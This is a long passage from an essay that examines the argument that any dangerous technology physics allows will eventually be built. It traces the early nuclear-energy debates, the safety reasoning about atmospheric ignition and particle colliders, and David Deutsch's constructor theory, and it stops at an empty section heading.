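# Whether physical or moral laws stop dangerous technologies, and whether engineering always finds another route

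## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

According to the inevitability argument, if the laws of physics allow a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced artificial intelligence, somebody will eventually build it, whatever anyone thinks of the ethics, because engineers who fail with one design try another. Physicists made this argument about the atomic bomb in 1945, and the founders of an AI company made it about the automation of all human work in 2025. Some of them reached the conclusion with regret and some with enthusiasm. If they are right, a ban can at best delay a technology, and a scientist who refuses to work on it only leaves the job to somebody else.

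Most people who make the argument do it in a sentence or two and leave its assumptions unspoken. Spelling them out takes two terms. A capability is what a technology lets people do, such as destroying a city with one bomb, as distinct from the particular device that does it. A route is one technical way of reaching a capability: enriched uranium and plutonium are two routes to the atomic bomb. The argument then runs:

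1. No known law of physics forbids the capability.
2. No moral law acts on events. The wrongness of building something does not by itself stop anyone from building it.
3. If one route fails, another will serve.
4. Someone will have the motive and the means.
5. Therefore someone will build it.

A physical law is a regularity that holds for all matter and energy. Conservation of energy, for example, needs no enforcement, because a machine designed to put out more energy than it takes in doesn't work. A moral law is a rule about how people ought to act, such as "do not kill the innocent." People can break a moral law, but it remains valid when they do.

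So someone can accept premise 2 and still believe in true moral laws. The premise is also compatible with moral constraints, meaning moral rules or beliefs that change what people build. If an engineer refuses to design a weapon because she thinks it is evil, her belief affects what gets built through her decision, so it falls under premise 4 with the other motives.

### From "nothing forbids it" to "it will happen"

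The first two premises describe what could happen, and most of what could happen never does, so nothing about the future follows from them yet. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components. A machine with 100 parts, each of ten possible kinds, has 10^100 possible designs, while the observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms. There must therefore be fairly simple machines that physics allows but nobody will ever build. Sandberg calls this an uninteresting complaint, which seems fair, since people care about capabilities and many of those machines would do the same few things. Still, it means that the conclusion doesn't follow from physical possibility alone.

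Knowing how to build something is not enough either. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a history of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control, Langdon Winner recalls that Hero of Alexandria had primitive versions of both a steam engine and a cart running on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, the cart was used to wheel a god onto the stage in plays, and no railway came of them. Winner also cites the art historian George Kubler's remark that the conditions for an event do not guarantee that it will happen where people can consider an action without taking it.

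The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which combines several claims. Some actor must want the capability enough to pay for it. That actor also needs the resources, so the capability must be feasible, meaning that some actor has or could soon obtain the knowledge and resources to achieve it. This is a narrower condition than being allowed by physics. There must be enough time to develop the capability before the motive fades or something cheaper meets the same need. Research in general must also continue, because a civilisation that has collapsed or frozen its own technology will not develop the capability.

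"Sooner or later" can be made precise. Let p_t be the chance that someone builds the thing in year t, given that nobody has built it before. The chance that it still does not exist after T years is the product

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_T).

If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of being developed each year, the chance that it remains undeveloped falls to 37 per cent after one century and below 1 per cent after five, so its eventual development is almost certain. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, perhaps because a taboo hardens or a substitute takes away the demand, the chance that it remains undeveloped never drops below about 98 per cent. Long stretches of time therefore support the inevitability argument only if motive and opportunity last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same reasoning in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) to whether civilisation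 could go on collapsing and recovering for ever. He argues that any pattern with some chance of breaking in each period will eventually break unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough.

Each premise needs different evidence. The first depends on whether nature prevents people from doing great harm, and on how much the known limits of physics rule out. The second matters only if moral law cannot hold technology back through the people who believe in it. Evidence on the third comes from cases in which one route closed and engineers either found another or didn't. The fourth needs a wider record, including things that people could have built but never did, weapons that states gave up, and civilian work that scientists and governments held back.

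### Preventing, delaying and steering

People also differ in what they mean by calling a technology inevitable. Some mean only that it can't be prevented, others that it can't be delayed or steered either. Preventing a technology means keeping anyone from ever obtaining the capability. Delaying it means making it arrive later. Steering it means changing what form it takes, what arrives before it, who controls it or what they do with it.

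People may be able to delay a technology even if nobody can prevent it. In the example above, cutting the yearly chance of development from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent still leaves the technology certain in the very long run, but raises the chance of getting through a century without it from 37 per cent to 90 per cent. The path to a technology can also vary even if its eventual arrival is certain. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, though she will predictably be at her destination after five. All four premises could therefore be true and still leave open whether people can steer a technology they cannot stop.

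The conclusion also varies in scope, from every capability that physics allows to only those that give their owner a large advantage over rivals. The first claim is far stronger, and a critic who finds one abandoned invention has refuted only that claim.

The boldest versions of the argument come close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choice does little to change. The term also covers a second idea, about technology's effect on society. Winner states the strong form of this idea as two hypotheses: the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. He finds that very few thinkers have accepted it without reservation. The inevitability argument does not depend on it, since someone could think that religion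 and law shape society more than machines do and still expect every useful weapon to get built.

### The physicists

Early versions of the argument came from people who had worked on the science behind the atomic bomb. When a group of captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg told them, according to his own later reconstruction, that the individual scientist is replaceable, and that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. Heisenberg thought this lessened Hahn's responsibility. But Hahn made the discovery at the end of 1938, and a delay of a few years could have pushed it past much of the war, so even on Heisenberg's account Hahn's work may have made an enormous difference.

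Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1947 he wrote that suppressing the new techniques would only put their development into the hands of "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". This is the familiar argument that "if we don't, somebody worse will", which uses the prediction that a technology will be developed anyway as a reason to help develop it.

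The mathematician John von Neumann acted on that kind of reasoning. In late 1949, when American scientists were split over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, he asked only "when do we start calculating?", according to *Passing of a Great Mind*, his obituary in *Life* magazine (Blair, 1957). He then went to Los Alamos and began on the mathematics. Blair credits his work on computers with bringing the American bomb forward by months. When someone predicts that a weapon will be built and then helps to build it, their own work becomes part of the evidence for the prediction.

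In *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, von Neumann (1955) set out his general view that the effects of technology now reached around the globe while political units remained small and unstable. He considered banning the worst technologies and rejected the idea. He doubted that anyone could separate useful techniques from harmful ones, so he expected any ban to reward whoever broke it, which meant it would have to apply worldwide. He thought an authority able to enforce such a ban could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. He also argued that prohibition went against what he called the whole ethos of the industrial age, and concluded that "for progress there is no cure."

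A stronger sentence circulates under von Neumann's name. The website Quote Project quotes him as saying that "technological possibilities are irresistible to man", and that if man can control the climate, he will. The line is not in his essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, where the closest sentence is a warning about new forms of warfare and control of the climate: "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited." That sentence is about using powers people already have, so it leaves open whether they must acquire them. He also writes that what people could do to the climate is "no index to what should be done".

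His forecasts suggest that a technology that will come eventually may not come soon. He thought that intervention in weather and climate would probably come within a few decades, on a scale then difficult to imagine, and that energy might by then be as free as air. Neither happened, and Sandberg notes that no one has yet achieved militarily useful weather modification.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

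In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He accepted much of what the physicists had said about feasibility. He thought genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) would soon give small groups the power to destroy on a vast scale. These technologies require knowledge more than rare materials, and some of their products might copy themselves. Joy had little hope for defences, which he expected to come too late or to be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

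He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and, where necessary, stop pursuing the knowledge that leads to them. As a precedent, he cited the United States, which had given up biological weapons unilaterally. He admitted that compliance would be harder to verify this time because companies were doing the work for profit. He wanted scientists to commit to an ethical code and report colleagues who broke it.

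Joy did not dispute the first three premises but attacked the fourth, because he thought motives could change once people understood the danger. Within weeks, a critic replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy's ideas about relinquishment were unrealistic and that he had ignored earlier work on the subject. An older objection, from von Neumann, is that the more valuable the forbidden thing is, the more a cheat stands to gain. I think most readers would agree that this objection is more damaging than the complaint that Joy ignored earlier work.

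### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom stated the argument most carefully. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, then "all important basic ..." will be obtained. He sets no date. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The claim covers capabilities, so it does not require anyone to build a particular machine.

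Bostrom gives two reasons why neglecting a technology would not permanently prevent the capability it offers. Researchers may reach that capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large but finite box. Where the sand falls determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. The comparison illustrates the conjecture well but is not evidence for it. Sand spreads through the box because nothing holds it back, and the two sides disagree about whether people can hold back research in a particular area.

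Bostrom says that the conjecture "is not tautological" and names two ways it could fail. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though they could. He adds that someone can accept the conjecture and still expect research to cease before the work is complete, and that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

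Others tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the claim. The *Technological completion conjecture* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, keeps the proviso about continued research but omits the words "important basic", so its version covers every capability the laws of physics allow. Sandberg instead weakens the claim, requiring only that an advanced civilisation either has each significant capability or could get it "if needed or desired". A society that knows how to make a terrible weapon but never makes one is then not a counterexample. This version is easier to believe, but it no longer implies that anyone will build the weapon.

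Sandberg also describes the conjecture as denying long-run path dependence, in which early choices or accidents shape which technologies come later. Because some possible capabilities might end civilisation, he sees good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true.

### Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, have made the most sweeping recent version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now. Bostrom's claim is much weaker, since he allows that funding decisions can bring some capabilities forward and that the order of arrival may affect how things turn out. Barnett and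 colleagues deny that anyone can do much to steer technology, citing simultaneous inventions and the similarities between civilisations that developed separately. They also have a stake in the answer, as their essay ends by inviting software engineers to come and "help accelerate the inevitable".

Their conclusion about prevention is narrower than their opening. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it, though they concede that delay and regulation may be possible even then. The claim doesn't cover a dangerous technology that has a good substitute or is slow to bring an advantage. They exclude nuclear power because other fuels serve the same purpose, and human cloning because any competitive advantage would take decades or longer.

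## Does nature itself prevent people from doing great harm?

The first premise of the inevitability argument is that no known law of physics forbids the dangerous capability. Some scientists, by contrast, have believed that nature is arranged so that people cannot do it much damage. The best-documented test of that belief is the dispute over atomic energy, from the early study of radioactivity to the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, traced the dispute through four decades of lectures, letters and newspaper reports. Several of those who doubted that atomic energy could be harnessed were the leading experts of their time, and much of what they said was true.

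### The ancient planet

In 1903 the British chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactive decay with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly "only awaiting a suitable detonator to cause the earth to revert to chaos." He later estimated that radioactive elements give off nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had previously obtained from the same weight of matter. They release it over billions of years, but he thought somebody might find a way to release it all in an instant.

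Soddy also saw the obstacle, which was that a decaying atom leaves the atoms around it unchanged, whereas each molecule that breaks up in an ordinary explosive helps to set off its neighbours. Every attempt to speed up the decay had also failed, as Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences in 1914. In 1922 he reassured a friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and added that he slept quite soundly.

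Rutherford treated the earth's history as an experiment. Rocks and oceans have been through heat, pressure and lightning for billions of years, so if some ordinary event could make them explode, one probably would have by now. This is a good reply to the fear that a careless chemist might blow up the planet, but a much weaker one to the question of what people could do with materials that nature never purified or put together. Rutherford did not separate the two questions in his letter.

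Other scientists were just as confident that atomic energy would come. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably gain control of it, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane also expected it, but thought travel to the moon would come first. The moon landing came 24 years after the bomb. Neither man had a workable method. Badash and colleagues point out that all the optimistic claims depended on making known processes more efficient, and that the doubters were right to think those processes inadequate.

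### Millikan's "fool-proof elements"

Robert Millikan, the American physicist who led the California Institute of Technology, went further than Rutherford. In 1930 he wrote that he was convinced "that the creator has put some fool-proof elements into his handiwork" and that people were powerless to do any "titanic physical damage". He was angry with Soddy for frightening the public.

Despite the theological wording, Millikan was arguing from measurements. *Available Energy* (Millikan, 1928) began with Einstein's equation E = mc², where E is energy, m is mass and c is the speed of light. A nuclear process can release energy only if the products weigh less than the ingredients, and the missing mass m then appears as energy mc². The Cambridge physicist Francis Aston had measured the masses of many atoms and drawn a smooth curve through the results. The mass per nuclear particle is lowest for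 medium-weight elements, around iron, and higher for very light and very heavy ones. Very heavy nuclei can therefore release energy by breaking up, and very light ones by joining together.

Millikan ruled out getting large amounts of energy by breaking atoms apart. According to Aston's curve, no element with an atomic weight below about 100 could release energy by emitting an alpha particle, the helium nucleus that radium gives off when it decays. These lighter elements make up more than 99 per cent of all matter, and people could break them apart only by putting energy in. Millikan thought the heavy elements were too rare to matter. He said their energy might, at most, "keep the corner peanut and popcorn man going" in a few towns.

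Millikan saw "not even a remote likelihood" that people could ever get energy by joining light nuclei, though this had looked more promising at first. Four hydrogen atoms of weight 1.008 outweigh one helium atom of weight 4 by nearly 1 per cent, so turning the hydrogen in the oceans into helium would supply practically unlimited energy. But Millikan believed that cosmic rays were the signals of this process, and that it took place only in the extreme cold of interstellar space.

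He was wrong to think that hydrogen nuclei join in the cold. They join inside hot stars, as the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had proposed in 1920, and Rutherford and two colleagues fused heavy hydrogen in the laboratory in 1934.

Millikan was also wrong about the heavy elements, although his data were good. He was right that the common elements can't release energy by falling apart. But a rare material may still be plentiful enough for a weapon, and Badash and colleagues note that even 1 per cent of the earth's crust is a very large amount. Millikan had also considered only small fragments such as alpha particles. The same curve implied that a uranium nucleus would release far more energy if it split into two middle-sized pieces. Badash and colleagues found almost no one who had discussed this, even though the numbers were available. Every reaction physicists had seen in heavy elements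 chipped off a small particle, and they didn't expect a nucleus to break in half.

### Moonshine

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, split lithium nuclei by using a machine to fire protons at them. One newspaper looked forward to the complete abolition of tiresome manual labour. Rutherford was irritated, and at a scientific meeting in September 1933 he said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine".

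The arithmetic supported his view. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt), but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus in the right way. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, splitting one nucleus takes 100 million million electronvolts, about six million times as much as the reaction releases. Einstein compared the method to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds.

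The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached a similar view in 1936. He thought still more violent impacts might one day make a whole nucleus explode, but he did not expect this to yield usable energy. He thought that goal was getting more distant as physicists learned more about nuclear reactions. He was extrapolating from a real trend, since physicists were learning more about why each known reaction wasted energy and had found nothing that suggested a way round it.

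Rutherford limited his public statement to the means and knowledge of the time, and he seems to have taken those limits seriously. Around 1930 he had quietly told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way to make them using little energy. A neutron carries no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had already said in 1934 that what was missing was a reaction that a neutron starts and that releases more neutrons.

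The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the same idea after reading about Rutherford's speech. Rutherford threw Szilard out of his office when he proposed an early version with protons, which would not have worked. Szilard then turned to neutrons and patented the principle in secret, but he suspected the wrong elements, first beryllium and later indium. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, and a month later he cabled to tell it to ignore the letter.

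### How a chain reaction dies out or grows

He had changed his mind because of discoveries about uranium. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, while a very energetic chemical reaction releases only a few. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that fission also releases neutrons, about 2.5 per split on average by the modern figure.

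Those neutrons may split other nuclei, and the neutrons from those may split more. Whether the process continues depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction begins with N fissions, then after n rounds the number in the latest round is

N × kⁿ.

Suppose a chain reaction begins with 1,000 fissions. If k is 0.9, the fiftieth round has about five fissions and the reaction soon stops, after about 10,000 fissions in all. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round has about 117,000 fissions, the hundredth has nearly 14 million, and the reaction keeps growing until the fuel runs low or flies apart.

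Each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, so k is above 1 if more than 40 per cent of them split another nucleus. The others escape, or other atoms absorb them without splitting. So a material in which 39 per cent of neutrons cause fissions is harmless, while one in which 41 per cent do can sustain a growing reaction. An experimenter could measure the first material and get no hint of what the second would do.

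Physicists at first found several reasons to think that k would stay below 1. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction to Frisch in early 1939, Frisch replied that there could not be enough neutrons for one, because uranium deposits still existed. He was applying Rutherford's argument from the age of the planet to a particular ore. In 1972, however, French scientists discovered that uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago, when natural uranium contained several times as much of the isotope that splits easily. Groundwater had slowed the neutrons, and the reaction had left the deposit in place.

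Enrico Fermi, the leading neutron physicist of the time, was also doubtful. When Szilard asked him around the start of February 1939 to keep fission research secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

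Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes Szilard's account of the disagreement. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. Szilard had the better case, since a needless precaution would have caused some delay in publishing, while a mistaken reassurance might have done far more harm. Fermi came to agree in March, after experiments had shown that neutrons were emitted.

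### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

In May 1940 the staff writer Jean Harrington (1940) published an article under this title in *Scientific American*. It described an experiment in which Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris put uranium in a tank of water with a neutron source and measured how the neutrons multiplied. The neutrons caused some fissions, those fissions caused fewer, and the reaction died out.

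The measurement was sound. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting the rare isotope uranium-235. But the hydrogen in ordinary water also absorbs many neutrons, so too few were left to split other nuclei, and k was below 1. The French physicists cautioned that the result might hold only for the conditions of their experiment. Harrington reported this caution but added that "most scientists agreed that it was very likely true in general," a passage Anders Sandberg quotes in *Don't Worry*, his essay on the article.

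Researchers were already proving this wrong in unpublished work. Weart's list of wartime secrets includes two results from that same spring. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, which made a reactor practical. Frisch, who had found comfort in the uranium deposits a year before, was now in England, where he and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235. Earlier estimates had run to tons.

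Engineers could raise k by surrounding uranium with something that absorbed fewer neutrons, or by using material that split more readily than natural uranium. Industrial plants later produced such material during the war. Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Badash and colleagues write that the reaction gave physicists confidence that no natural law was likely to rule out a nuclear weapon.

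Sandberg concludes that "the natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state." This also applies to the French tank of water, even though the tank was already artificial. Joliot's team had tested one of a great many possible arrangements, and Harrington told readers that something could not happen when it had only failed to happen in that tank.

Bohr had made a more careful objection in April 1939, when he told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could expect to separate enough uranium-235 because "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." He was right that the task was enormous, and the United States eventually spent about two billion dollars on it. But his argument depends on cost and motive, so it holds only until some government decides that a bomb is worth the expense.

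### When is an impossibility argument safe?

According to Sandberg, evidence that something does not happen under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions, if the result extrapolates smoothly to other conditions, or if the impossibility bears on the risk itself.

Harrington's article fails because its conclusion depends on conditions that engineers could change, by replacing the water and changing the uranium. It also fails because it extrapolates across a threshold, k = 1, above which a chain reaction grows instead of dying out. Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 makes a reaction last only a little longer, and someone who extrapolated from those results would wrongly expect a reaction at 1.1 to die out too.

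Some of the impossibilities cited in the early debate had little to do with the risk. Rutherford was right in 1914 that nobody could speed up radioactive decay, and heating or crushing uranium still does not make it decay appreciably faster. But an atomic bomb works by splitting nuclei with neutrons, a different process that nobody had thought of in 1914. Millikan's point about common elements has the same weakness. Nobody can get energy by breaking up iron or oxygen, but atomic bombs do not need to use those elements.

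Sandberg joins his three conditions with "or", so an impossibility can meet his standard just by being directly relevant to a risk. That seems too weak, because a relevant impossibility can stop holding when somebody changes the set-up, as the French result did. It makes more sense to require relevance in every case, plus either fixed conditions or a smooth extrapolation. Some reassurances meet this stricter standard, including two about the destruction of the whole planet.

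### Igniting the atmosphere

During the war Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If that released enough heat to fuse the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

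According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first atomic bomb test, Emil Konopinski had shown before the July 1945 test that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Fermi still took joking bets on the night of the test on whether it would destroy the world. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946.

The three physicists compared how fast burning air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. It loses energy because fast electrons give off light when nuclei deflect them, and the light escapes through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made the reaction most likely to spread. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide, although nobody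 had measured this, and that all the energy from each reaction stays nearby to heat the air.

Even so, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The report calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. At its lowest it was only about 1.6, a margin the authors found disquietingly thin, but it fell that low only at temperatures just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. Their summary, most of which is reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that reaching such a temperature would take bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned. Even then, electrons would pass more energy to the escaping light and stop the reaction.

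Bethe (1946) had published a simpler argument that March. An atomic bomb heats the air or water around it to about a million degrees, he wrote, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain the same common elements as air and water. If those elements could react explosively at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, they would already have done so in the stars. Bethe calculated that one of the fastest reactions there takes millions of years, at least 10^14 times slower than an explosion. Stars keep burning only because they are large enough to trap their heat, whereas a small hot region in the ocean would lose it to the surrounding water almost at once.

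Like Rutherford, Bethe appealed to what had already happened in nature. But Bethe knew which condition mattered, and stars far exceeded the level the bomb could reach. He used the stars only as supporting evidence, because physicists knew their internal temperatures from theory. His main case rested on calculations from quantum mechanics, which laboratory experiments had confirmed at similar energies.

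The 1946 report does well on Sandberg's test too. Engineers could build hotter bombs, but the report had covered the whole range of temperatures, which the French team could not do with one tank of water. Engineers cannot easily change the composition of the air and sea. In 1979 two American weapons physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the sea would take about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as it contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

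The physicists were still not certain. Their report left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, who retells the story in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, wonders whether people today would accept such odds. The origin of the figure is unclear, because comparing energy rates does not produce a probability.

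### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Physicists returned to the same kind of question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Critics raised three possibilities. The collisions might create a black hole. They might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched until the earth became, in a phrase quoted in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), "an inert hyperdense sphere about one hundred metres across." Or they might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change destroys ordinary matter as it spreads.

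The main reply was that these collisions happen in nature all the time. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the earth, the moon and every star. If such collisions could destroy a planet, astronomers should see the results. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, against fears of vacuum decay. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions (2008)* applies it to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. A proton from space needs about 10^17 electronvolts of energy to match one of the collider's collisions, and detectors have recorded cosmic rays with a thousand times as much.

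The argument works for colliders but failed for uranium because a collider reproduces, in front of detectors, a collision that already happens elsewhere, while a reactor or a bomb depends on how engineers arrange materials. The survival of uranium ore is not evidence about arrangements that no ore deposit has ever had. Large machines look more frightening than they should partly because people confuse total energy with energy density. The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* points out that if total energy were what mattered, a batter hitting a fastball would be doing a far more dangerous experiment than any accelerator.

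Still, cosmic-ray collisions differ slightly from those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates moves at great speed and may pass through the earth. When two beams meet head-on in a collider, they can create something almost motionless, which might stay. To assess the risk from tiny black holes, physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast-moving ones. Those stars have survived too. Theory also predicts that such black holes would evaporate.

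The earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the earth if it had been destroyed. Even if such disasters were common, all observers would live on planets that had escaped them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this objection in 2005 and proposed a way to avoid it. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before disaster had much time to strike. The earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

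Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), treat this as a demonstrated flaw in an argument that had been central to the safety case for RHIC. They conclude that a risk estimate should include the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Several independent arguments can reduce that part of the risk, so it helps that Bethe had arguments from both quantum mechanics and the stars. The same reasoning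 applies again whenever experiments go beyond what earlier arguments covered, so the RHIC review recommends reconsidering black holes and vacuum decay each time a new machine reaches higher energies.

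## How much do the known limits of physics rule out?

The laws of physics may put some dangerous capabilities out of reach, even if nature was not arranged for human safety. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch thinks these laws are the only permanent obstacle. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he divides all conceivable changes to the physical world into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that are "achievable, given the right knowledge". The reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quote the full sentence, which covers any change "to be performed in a given time with given resources". His claim therefore allows for limits on speed and resources. For example, a city that people could build in ten years may be impossible to build in a day.

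### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (2012) gives the reasoning behind the claim in *Constructor Theory*. He defines a constructor as anything that can perform a task, such as turning ore into metal, and then perform it again. Factories and chemical catalysts are roughly constructors. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it.

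Deutsch argues that no task allowed by the laws of nature is out of reach forever. If nobody ever performs a task, that may be an accident, or people may lack knowledge or wealth that they could later acquire. The only other explanation is an obstacle that would remain whatever anybody learned. But a true statement that such an obstacle exists would itself be a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the task.

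The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that Deutsch's principle is a tautology, since people can obviously solve a problem if they know how. It answers that Deutsch is claiming there are no barriers to knowledge. Even so, nobody can use his principle to determine whether a particular machine is possible, because he counts every permanent obstacle as a law, including laws that nobody has discovered. The inevitability argument starts from a weaker premise, that no *known* law forbids a capability. Deutsch notes that physics in its usual form can show that a task is impossible, but can't show that one is possible until somebody has designed a device that performs it. He adds that disputes over controlled fusion or immortality have so far rested more on intuition than on science.

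The blog post *A Note on Constructor-Theoretic 'Possibility'* (2025) raises a different objection, that the universe's initial state may exclude things the laws alone would allow. According to the post, Deutsch replies that quantum theory implies a vast number of parallel timelines, so something very close to any permitted task should happen in one of them, even carving a planet-sized bust of Napoleon. If the initial state prevented a whole class of permitted tasks, that would be a new regularity in nature, and nobody should assume one unless it helps to explain something.

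This reply depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* under the same title, objects that Deutsch too readily treats the many timelines as a simple consequence of the theory's central equation. Even if the bust exists in some timeline, a forecaster still wants to know what will happen in this one.

For forecasting, it also matters where the materials come from. Deutsch calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes gathering everything it needs, after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. He accepts that people's ability to perform such a task depends partly on local conditions. The inhabitants of a planet without heavy elements could not build a fission bomb from what they found there, though no law forbids the bomb. Money matters too. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025),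 an edited version of his 2011 review, the science writer John Horgan argued that physics had stalled because taxpayers and politicians were reluctant to pay for bigger accelerators.

Deutsch also uses "impossible" in a narrower sense than usual. As *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021) points out, he means that nothing can perform the task repeatedly and to any desired accuracy, so an "impossible" task might still happen once. The current version of the theory, set out in *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026), still requires a constructor to work in a cycle. That requirement makes sense for factories and engines, but calling a task impossible in this sense does not rule out a catastrophe, which has to happen only once.

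Deutsch also does not predict that people will do everything they can. He writes that almost every possible transformation would happen through people who create the necessary knowledge and choose to use it for that purpose, and he counts moral knowledge as a significant influence on that choice.

### Finite matter and too many machines

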